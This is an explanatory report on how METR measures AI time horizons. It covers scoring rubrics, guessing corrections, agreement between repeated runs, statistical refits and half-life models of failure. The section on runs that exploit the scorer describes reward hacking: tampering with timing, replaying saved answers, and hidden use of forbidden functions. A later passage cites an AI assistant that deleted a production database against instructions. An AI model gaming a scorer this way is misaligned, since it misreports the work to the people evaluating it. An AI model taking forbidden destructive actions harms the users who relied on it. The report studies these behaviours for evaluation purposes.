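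METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates a model's horizon even when only its overall score on a benchmark is available. METR assumes that the model's curve has the average steepness found on METR's own tasks, then finds the horizon at which the predicted average over the benchmark's tasks equals the published score. When METR tested this method on its own tasks, where it could also do the full calculation, the two horizons always differed by less than a factor of two and usually by less than 25%.

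The shortcut goes wrong when the assumed steepness is wrong and the score is far from 50%. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark of one-hour tasks. The implied horizon is almost 16 hours if the steepness is 0.8, but only 3 hours if it is 2. METR found this problem on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark where success falls much more steeply with task length than on METR's own tasks. The shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a far longer horizon than the full calculation did. A high overall score on short tasks is therefore poor evidence about success on long ones, even when every task has a human completion time.

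### Rubrics, steps and prices

Some benchmarks score large, open-ended tasks with a rubric, a list of weighted requirements. The best-known example is OpenAI's PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Its rubrics divide each paper into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, which cover whether the code is there, whether it runs, and whether its results match the paper's. A judge marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not met, and the weighted marks add up to a score for the whole attempt.

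A rubric is useful when complete success is so rare that every model's success rate would be near zero. It can also show where a model fails, for example if it writes plausible code but never checks whether the code runs. However, the score depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose a rubric gives 50% for writing the code, 20% for running it and 30% for matching the results. A model that writes all the code but never runs it earns 50%. If matching the results were worth 80% and the other two 10% each, the same work would earn 10%. Neither score is a probability, so a 50% rubric score is unrelated to a 50% time horizon.

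Counting completed steps is a simpler version of the same idea that needs no weights, but it treats all steps as equal. In an eight-hour job with ten steps, nine might take a person 10 minutes each and the last six and a half hours. A model that completed only the nine short steps would finish 90% of the steps but less than 20% of the work. Weighting each step by its human completion time would fix this, but it would require timing people on every step separately.

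The meaning of a partial score also depends on whether each step needs the result of the one before. If it does, a model that fails at step three of a ten-step job gets no chance at the remaining seven, and its score of 20% doesn't show whether it could have done them. If the steps are independent, the model attempts all ten, and a score of 20% means that it failed eight. Step counts from these two kinds of job therefore aren't directly comparable.

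Tasks can also be weighted by price. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that paid more than $1 million in total, reports how much of that money a model would have earned. Buyers care about this figure, but a few expensive jobs can dominate it. Price also doesn't work as a substitute for human time. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1, and concluded that a "task value horizon" would probably not be meaningful.

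### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice question, even a model that knows nothing scores above zero. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a raw success rate of 50% is less impressive than it looks. METR corrects for this when it estimates horizons on multiple-choice benchmarks by adding a chance accuracy, c, to the success curve. The usual form of such a correction is

p(t) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^b)

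The second term is the ordinary curve, scaled to fit between the guessing rate and 100%. When the task length equals h, a model choosing among four options is right 62.5% of the time, because it solves half of the questions and guesses a quarter of the others correctly. If the steepness is 0.8, ignoring guessing and using the length at which the raw rate falls to 50% would give a horizon 2.4 times as long as h.

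The original curve of Kwa and colleagues has no term for guessing, although some of the tasks that take people a few seconds are multiple choice. This could overstate the abilities of the oldest and weakest models, such as GPT-2, whose 50% horizon was only 2 seconds. It should make little difference on eight-hour tasks, since random guessing almost never produces a working program. Guessing could matter more on long tasks whose answer is a single word or number, so a careful designer would make sure there are too many possible answers for guessing to work often.

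### Reading time off a graded score

A graded score can also be converted into the number of hours people need to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note of 30 November by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot of this approach. All participants had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, much like the first RE-Bench task in the table above. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active human time.

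METR then found that people with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives a speed-up of 1.8.

The older model's result serves as the threshold, so no one has to decide in advance how fast a good script should be. Unlike a score, the answer is also in a unit a manager can use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggested that a measure of productivity may be more relevant than a time horizon in fields where tasks that take people longer are no harder for models.

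But a ratio of hours can make a small difference in quality look large, or a large one look small. Suppose people work 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, and that with either model, every doubling of the working time cuts the script's running time by 10%. After eight hours, the Fable 5 group's script would take about 9% less time to run than the Opus 4.6 group's. If every doubling halved the running time instead, it would take about 45% less. A company that wants the best script it can get in a day would care about this difference in running time, while a company with a fixed target would care about the 1.8-fold speed-up.

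The pilot's participants were people working with a model, so the result doesn't show how often either model would have succeeded alone. The pilot compared the two models only with each other, so it also doesn't show how much slower people without AI would have been. A single task can't show whether 1.8 is typical of research work or specific to speeding up scripts, where a clock gives immediate feedback on every change.

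### Runs that exploit the scorer

All of these rules rely on a high score reflecting good work. A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. On a task that rewards speed, it might change how the scoring program measures time, or save the answers from an earlier run and read them back. The scoring program then records a fast script with correct output and marks it as a pass.

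One RE-Bench task shows why automatic checks are not enough. The worker has to build a text model from a limited set of operations that excludes some standard functions. Kwa and colleagues report that AI models sometimes use the forbidden functions indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect, but that this cheating did not meaningfully affect their results.

METR looks for exploits after the runs finish and before it fits the curve. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. An exploit that nobody flags stays in the data as a pass. METR also checks whether the token limit was high enough, because a model that runs out of tokens could be marked as failing a task it was able to complete.

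Even a small share of exploits can affect a model's time horizon. Suppose that a tenth of the passes at every task length are exploits for the invented model from the first section, which has a 50% horizon of 8 hours. If the reviewers rescore them all as failures, the 50% horizon drops to about 6 hours. The 80% horizon drops proportionally further, from 1.4 hours to about 36 minutes, because the model now needs to pass almost 89% of runs by the original count to keep 80% after the review. Horizons at high success rates leave little room for failures, so they depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are.

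How strictly to score a run is partly a matter of judgement. Reading saved answers from a file is clearly cheating if the instructions ask for a general program. A run that speeds up a script by skipping a calculation that happens not to affect the test data is harder to score, since a human engineer might do the same and call it an optimisation. Two careful reviewers could disagree about such a run, and the instructions may not settle it. For TH1.1, METR went further than rescoring individual runs and revised exploitable tasks, which helps every later measurement.

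## Repeated runs of the same task: where a 50% success rate comes from

Repeated runs can show whether a 50% success rate comes from passing half of the tasks every time or from passing every task half the time. METR described GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, at a time when it estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and passed only some runs on the remaining third.

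METR found that all six of GPT-5's runs ended the same way on about two thirds of these tasks. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each task, that would happen on only about 3% of them.

METR usually runs each task only six times per model, so "always" and "never" are approximate. A model with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time, and a model with a 61% chance will do so about 5% of the time. With enough runs, GPT-5 would probably fail some of the "always" tasks and pass some of the "never" tasks.

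### How often runs agree

In their reanalysis of METR's data, Drew Nguyen and Fithian also measured how often runs agree. They took each pair of one AI system and one task, and found that all the runs had the same result in 83% of the pairs. They then calculated how much agreement to expect if the success curve gave the right probability for every task and the runs were independent. When a model passes a task with probability p, the chance that n runs all agree is

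p^n + (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that six runs all give the same result is 3% when p is 0.5 and 94% when p is 0.99. Across all pairs of models and tasks, the predicted share with matching results was about 60%. This figure is high because many pairs are trivial or hopeless, such as GPT-2 on an eight-hour task. Pairs with mixed results should therefore make up about 40% of the total, but they make up only 17%.

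The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. The success curve assigns every two-hour task the same probability, even though the model can do some of them easily and others not at all. But runs could also have the same outcome because of a shared fault. If METR starts six runs together and a server breaks, all six may fail on a task that the model can do.

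Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for such shared faults by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Pairs from the same batch were no more likely to both pass. The estimated extra correlation was −0.04 in TH1.1 (interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 in TH1 (interval −0.11 to 0.12). However, in Zhao's simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13% of the time, so shared faults could still explain a small part of the agreement.

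When runs agree this often, extra runs add little information about the success rate at a given length, so Nguyen and Fithian give less weight to pairs with many runs in one of their statistical models. If a model's results follow the GPT-5 pattern, with a 50% chance of success on each task in the variable third, the correlation between two runs of the same task, ρ, is 2/3. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of runs per task, six runs of one task give about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks. The 180 results from six runs on each of 30 tasks therefore estimate the success rate about as precisely as single runs on 42 tasks would.

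### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two measures describe what repeated runs achieve. One is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, which researchers write as pass@k. The other is the probability that all k runs pass, which they write as pass^k. For a task that the model passes with probability p, and with independent runs, these are

at least one of k: 1 − (1 − p)^k

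all k: p^k

For a group of tasks, each measure is the average of its values on the individual tasks. Using the group's average success rate in the formulas gives the wrong answer unless every task has the same p. Three invented models, each with a 50% success rate, show how much the results can differ with four runs.

| Invented model | One run | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
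| All-or-nothing: passes half the tasks every time, the rest never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip: passes every task half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Mixed: passes a third every time, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 65% | 35% |

In the mixed model, the reliable third of the tasks adds 33 percentage points to both measures. The variable third adds 31 points to "at least one of four", because four coin flips produce at least one head 15 times in 16, but only 2 points to "all four". More attempts could raise the "at least one" rate from 65% to at most 67%.

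The mixed model's results resemble GPT-5's, but a real model may not have a 50% success rate on each variable task. If its success rates on those tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two figures would be 60% and 40%.

With real data, the probability p is unknown, and the share of runs that passed is a poor substitute for it when estimating the chance that k runs all pass. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses the standard correction, which estimates this chance from s passes in n runs as C(s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model passes five of six runs. Of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs, five leave out the failure, so the estimated chance that four runs all pass is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

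*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold on 107 tasks. The last two columns below show the results that the same average success rate would produce if all tasks within each difficulty level were equally likely to be solved.

| Difficulty | Tasks | One run | At least one of three | All three | Expected, at least one | Expected, all three |
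|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 40% | 56% | 22% | 78% | 6% |
| Medium | 41 | 28% | 44% | 15% | 63% | 2% |
| Hard | 34 | 14% | 32% | 3% | 36% | 0.3% |

On the easy and medium tasks, the results resembled the mixed model above, with some tasks solved on every run and a larger group never solved. On the hard tasks, by contrast, the AI solved 11 at least once but only one on all three runs, which is close to what one would expect if each hard task had the same 14% chance of success per run. More attempts therefore helped most, proportionally, on the tasks where a single run was least likely to succeed. These results come from one AI with three runs per task, and the difficulty levels are not human completion times, so the pattern may not carry over to METR's long tasks.

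*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) finds that success on a single attempt and consistent success over repeated attempts diverge as tasks take longer, which benchmarks that run short tasks once each can't measure.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures agreement between runs by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that passed. The result is 1 if every run ended the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Over many runs, the all-or-nothing model would score 1, the coin-flip model 0 and the mixed model 0.67. Of the tracker's 15 agents, the three with accuracy closest to 50% score 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. These scores are much closer to the mixed model's than to the coin-flip model's, although having few runs per task inflates them somewhat. With five runs per task, a coin-flip model would average 0.2 instead of 0.

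A high score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency, while the most accurate, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. The Princeton researchers find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail often.

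### The horizon for four successes out of four

A time horizon can also be defined as the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of passing four runs out of four, rather than the length at which it passes half of its runs. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated this horizon from METR's data in *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint. According to Zhao, the four-out-of-four horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one under TH1 and 2.39 times shorter under TH1.1, as a geometric mean over models. The two collections share 155 tasks, so the similar figures are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

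For the invented model with an 8-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.8, dividing by 2.39 gives a four-out-of-four horizon of about 3.3 hours. If the model either always or never passed each task, this horizon would stay at 8 hours. If the model were equally likely to pass every task of a given length, it would need an 84% success rate on single runs for a 50% chance of passing all four, and the horizon would fall to one hour. The measured ratio puts the horizon well between these extremes.

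It also fits METR's description of GPT-5. If the curve for four successes is as steep as the ordinary curve, as it is in Zhao's theoretical model, a ratio of 2.39 implies that the invented model passes all four runs on about 33% of eight-hour tasks, close to the mixed model's 35%. METR gives its breakdown into thirds only for GPT-5 and only for tasks of up to three hours. But Merlet Echavarría's average covers many models, which suggests that the pattern is fairly general for tasks near a model's horizon.

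A factor of 2.4 is about one and a quarter doublings, so at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, models would need a little over five months to pass four runs out of four on tasks of the length where they now pass half of single runs. This assumes the ratio stays the same as models improve, which an average over past models can't show.

Agreement between runs also contains information about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on, which single runs can't reveal.

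### When to retry, and which tasks to trust

Retrying helps only on tasks whose result varies from run to run. Under the coin-flip model, the next attempt has a 50% chance of success no matter how many have failed. Under the mixed model, each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the AI never passes, so the chance of success falls from 50% on the first attempt to 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three.

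The user must also be able to recognise a success. On a benchmark, the scoring program does this. Without such a check, a user who runs the mixed model four times and picks one result at random will have a correct result only 50% of the time, even though at least one of the four is correct in 65% of cases.

If a model never succeeds at a task, that result applies only to the scaffold and instructions used. Princeton researchers found that sensitivity to the wording of instructions varies substantially between models, so rewording the instructions might work even when rerunning the task with the same ones would not.

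For some work, a failed run does damage that a second attempt can't undo, so the relevant figure is the chance that every run succeeds rather than the chance that at least one does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to.

The risk of delegating at a 50% success rate also depends on what the user knows. Suppose a company has 30 two-hour jobs that match the mixed model's pattern. If the manager knows which ten the model always passes and which ten it always fails, she can delegate the first ten and expect them all to succeed, give the second ten to people, and try the model on the rest where she can check the results. If she doesn't know which are which and delegates all 30, she can expect 15 good results and 15 bad ones, and she has to check every one to find out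 which to keep.

Experience can provide this knowledge when a job recurs. After four successes in a row on the same task, the mixed model has a 97% chance of a fifth, while the coin-flip model's chance would still be 50%.

But a recurring job is rarely exactly the same task. A monthly report has new data every month, and success on March's figures may not carry over to April's. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* tested this kind of variation on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage requests and incidents. Each type of task came in ten versions with different records and values. An agent that worked through predefined tools completed at least one version for 33 to 55% of the task types, depending on which of four models it used, but it never completed all ten versions of any type.

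For a new task, the user might ask the agent how confident it is. The Princeton tracker measures how useful the answer would be. It compares pairs of tasks, one that the agent solved and one that it failed, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the solved one. Guessing would score 50%. The 15 agents score between 54% and 75%, and the most accurate agent is one of the two at 54%. Princeton's researchers find that this ability has not improved consistently as models have become more accurate, and in some cases has got worse.

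## Statistical reanalysis: the shape of the curve and higher success rates

METR's success curve assumes that all tasks of the same length have the same chance of success, and that this chance falls along a particular S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Several researchers have refitted METR's data without one or both of these assumptions. Their refits change the estimated time horizons a good deal, especially at 80%, but change the estimated success rate on eight-hour tasks much less.

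### Two parameters, three horizons

The success curve has only two parameters, the 50% horizon h and the steepness b. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), and the 20% horizon is h multiplied by 4^(1/b). The 50% horizon is therefore the geometric mean of the other two, whatever the model's actual results are.

Suppose METR tests the invented 8-hour model on equal numbers of tasks of three lengths. The model passes 80% of the 1.4-hour tasks, 50% of the 8-hour tasks and 20% of the 45-hour tasks, so the curve with b = 0.8 fits perfectly. A new version passes 35% of the 45-hour tasks and does as well as before on the rest. The best-fitting curve is flatter, with b at about 0.57. The 50% horizon rises from 8 hours to 12, but the 80% horizon falls from 85 minutes to 63, even though the new version does no worse at any of the three lengths.

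For this reason, Kwa warns in METR's January note that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon. He would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, constrained never to rise as tasks get longer. METR kept the simple formula partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought and partly because its tasks could support at most a couple of extra parameters. Fitting also has to be fast, since reproducing the results already takes about 300,000 fits.

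Results on easy tasks can distort the long end of the curve. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March note, altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The fitting rule heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as large a penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. Models do sometimes fail very easy tasks, so the fitted curve is flatter to avoid such confident predictions. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are few results at the long end to lower the curve there.

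### Refitting Claude Opus 4.6

The curves were even flatter until METR corrected its regularisation on 3 March 2026. METR's software had subtracted a penalty proportional to b² from the measure of fit, which made every curve too shallow. The penalty lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to shorten those of weak ones, and generally shortened 80% horizons.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One curve never rises above 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another method averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with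 the same steepness for all models predicted best. METR's data evidently contain too little information to estimate a separate steepness for each model.

Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's guesses within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because their times were overestimated, so models that pass them get credit for too many hours. Barry estimated the effect by adding noise to the times, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%.

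That extrapolation is very uncertain because the added noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the 50% horizon in others. A cruder check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. The noise correction also lowers horizons, whereas ErnestScribbler found that correcting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. Applying both corrections might leave Opus 4.6's horizon close to its original estimate.

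The table compares four analyses of Opus 4.6. The success rates in each row follow from its two horizons, and some of the horizons are back-calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 1 hour | At 8 hours | At 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12 h 0 min | 1 h 10 min | 81% | 56% | 37% |
| One steepness for all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 86% | 51% | 26% |
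| Corrected curve, public tasks removed | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 78% | 48% | 28% |
| Corrected curve, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 83% | 49% | 26% |

The longest estimate of the 50% horizon is 1.7 times the shortest, but the estimated success rates at 8 hours are all between 48% and 56%. The curve is so flat that a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in the horizon. The dispute over the horizon therefore matters little to someone deciding whether to delegate an eight-hour task.

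The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these refits. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's corrected 50% horizon. If the curve's steepness stayed the same, the success rate on eight-hour tasks could be anywhere from 44% to 78%.

### Are models becoming less reliable for their horizon?

Published figures seem to show 80% horizons growing more slowly than 50% horizons. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of 5.5. For Opus 4.6, METR's corrected figures give a ratio of about 10. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold.

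The two pairs aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5's pair comes from TH1 and predates the correction. Correcting it would make GPT-5's curve steeper and its ratio smaller, so the contrast would probably grow. But the ratio depends entirely on the steepness, which METR's data determine poorly. A fit with one steepness for all models predicts unseen tasks better, and it gives every model the same ratio, about 5.2. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that newer models are less reliable relative to their horizon. On its results page, METR describes the trends in 50% and 80% horizons as very similar.

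### Typical tasks and average tasks

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) makes a more serious criticism, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and exam questions' difficulties together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but it also has a random component. A task one standard deviation harder than expected is as hard as a typical task that takes humans 4.7 times as long.

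An 80% horizon could then mean either the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of runs on average across all tasks of that length. Suppose a model's chances of passing three two-hour tasks are 99%, 90% and 30%. Its chance on the middle task is 90%, but its average is 73%, because the hard task lowers the average far more than the easy one can raise it. In Moss's statistical model, the two definitions agree at 50%, because the easy and hard tasks balance.

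At an 80% success rate, Moss found a gap of roughly a factor of ten, and more for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for the average over tasks. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the average matters in practice because users don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard. The correction would move forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers all models' horizons together.

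A statistician who works with METR replied below Moss's post, agreeing that the average is the right target but disputing the size of the correction. METR fits its curve to the runs on all tasks, including unusually hard ones, so failures on the hard tasks already flatten the curve. Moss conceded that METR's curve doesn't describe typical tasks but doubted that it properly captures the average either. The statistician's own model, which also averaged over the differences between tasks, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models.

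The two analyses treat guessed human times differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. If METR guesses that a task takes 30 minutes when it really takes three hours, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Moss analysed guessed and measured times together, which makes the differences in difficulty look larger. The METR statistician calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed.

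A calculation also favours METR's estimate. It assumes a 50% horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses Moss's 21 minutes as the 80% horizon for typical tasks. If difficulty varies by Moss's factor of 4.7 and follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, averaging over that variation gives an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes, which is close to METR's 15 minutes and far from Moss's 0.8 minutes. Moss's figure must therefore depend on something besides this variation, perhaps on the statistical model's allowance for tasks that barely separate strong AI models from weak ones.

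One of Drew Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models lets difficulty vary even among tasks of the same length and averages over that variation. For the strongest AI systems, its success curves are nearly the same as simple logistic curves. Given how much the 80% horizons change between Barry's refits, they could plausibly be off by a factor of two, but not by a factor of ten.

### Equal ratios of time are not equal steps in ability

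Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. Their simpler model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is a steepness shared by all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty. The logistic curve with a shared steepness is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline instead, with the same f for all 26 systems. Barry had also tried splines, but fitted one to each AI model separately, which leaves little data for each.

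To check their estimates, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models scored better than the shared-steepness logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems, mainly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall within the flat stretch. Some of these systems' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

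On a chart of time horizons, a system with a 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon. In Nguyen and Fithian's refit, the two systems have similar success rates at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A small gain in ability was enough to move a system's time horizon across most of the flat part of the curve.

METR's chart remains a good guide to ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the scores and horizons agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption gives some systems the wrong horizon in hours, but hardly changes the estimated gaps in ability between them.

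This matters for tasks longer than the 30 hours covered by TH1.1, where difficulty might flatten out again or rise more steeply. If week-long tasks were only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, a modest improvement could lift a model's horizon from a day to a week. A logistic fit would not show this, because it assumes a straight line throughout. The only way to find out is to test models on tasks of those lengths, as Kinniment and colleagues have begun to do with TH2.

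### Replacing 50% with the human success rate

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success rate with a human baseline. It fits one success curve to METR's human attempts and another to each model's runs, then defines the model's horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. Below that length, the model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period. This trend suggests that models will match people at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

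Much of this speed could come from the two curves having similar steepness, because a small shift in one then moves their crossing point a long way. If the model's curve has steepness b and the human curve a smaller steepness c, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by b/(b − c) doublings. With b = 0.8 and c = 0.58, that is 3.6 doublings, which alone would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. The human curve is also unreliable, since METR's pay scheme probably lowered people's success on long tasks. With better incentives, the models' curves would cross the human curve at shorter task lengths.

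### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Critics have also objected that METR's chart for 2025 relies on very few tasks. The leading models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in this range. If a model attempts each task six times and its results are as consistent across runs as GPT-5's, its success rate on those tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If the curve's steepness is 0.8, those 14 tasks alone could determine the horizon only to within a factor of three in either direction. The fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, but they improve the estimate only to the extent that the curve has the right shape.

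The larger collection, TH1.1, is only a partial test of this objection because it shares most of its tasks with TH1. METR used it to measure five models whose TH1 horizons were between about one and five hours. All five horizons rose, by between 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 55% for GPT-5, and all stayed within their TH1 error bars. The doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. So the objection is right about individual models, whose horizons can change a lot with the tasks. But if the rapid growth had been an artifact of the original tasks, adding 73 more should have slowed it, but growth became faster.

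A related worry is that developers could raise a model's horizon by training it on tasks like METR's, whose topics are public. Barry removed the 34 tasks in TH1.1 (about 15% of the total) whose instructions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10% in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its machine-learning research problems, Opus 4.5 passed between 0 and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems. A few tasks accounted for almost five hours of its horizon. Removing the public tasks can't rule out training on the private tasks' general subject matter, because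 any advantage from that training would remain.

For newer models, there are too few long tasks. The long tasks added in TH1.1 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was more than five times the estimate.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

In METR's January note, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. If a model's true success rate were 99%, it would pass 300 out of 300 tasks only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the true rate is above 99%. With 30 tasks, a perfect score would rule out only rates below about 90%. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths, and ten bands of 300 would require 3,000.

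The tasks need to be varied because a model might pass every run on 30 familiar kinds of task and still fail whenever a job involves, say, an unusual file format. If such jobs make up 2% of a user's work, the model can't reach a 99% success rate on that work.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% have broken scoring programs or impossible instructions, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon is measured as zero. Kwa therefore wants far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. METR adds that many of the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. Barry mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, so a human 99% horizon might be hard to find as well.

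Reading the 99% horizon off a curve fitted to today's tasks gives almost arbitrary answers. For Opus 4.6, it is 19 seconds on METR's corrected curve and about 2 minutes on the curve with a shared steepness. To reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 1,900 hours (roughly a working year) on the shared-steepness curve, but about 18,000 hours with the steepness of METR's corrected curve for Opus 4.6.

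## Theoretical models: why success falls as tasks get longer

METR has too few results at very high success rates to show which curve is correct in that range. A theory of why models fail more often on longer tasks would help, because it would imply a particular curve. The main theories give roughly similar predictions for tasks near a model's 50% horizon, but their predictions differ by large factors for much shorter and much longer tasks.

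### A half-life in human time

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of human completion time, however far into the task it has got. The hazard is the rate at which a model that has not yet failed fails, per unit of human completion time, so the proposal is that the hazard is constant. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length:

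S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord describes h as the model's half-life, measured in human working time. A model with an 8-hour half-life has an 8.3% chance of failing in each hour of a task. It completes half of 8-hour tasks and a quarter of 16-hour tasks.

Under this theory, doubling the length of a task squares a model's success rate, because the model has to get both halves right. A model that succeeds at 8-hour tasks 50% of the time would therefore succeed at 16-hour tasks only 25% of the time.

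The hazard would be constant if a long task were a chain of subtasks, each with its own independent risk of failure, and if failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. How one divides the task doesn't matter, since one 60-minute subtask carries the same risk as six 10-minute ones combined.

Solving the formula for task length gives a horizon of h × log₂(1/p) at success rate p, where h is the model's half-life. A model with an 8-hour half-life therefore has a horizon of 2.6 hours at 80% success, 1.2 hours at 90% and 7 minutes at 99%. The table compares these results with METR's logistic curve for the same 50% horizon.

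| | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 1.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 2.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Success at 16 hours | 25% | 36% |
| Success at 32 hours | 6% | 25% |
| Success at 80 hours | 0.1% | 14% |

A constant hazard is better news for someone delegating short tasks and much worse news for someone with a two-week project.

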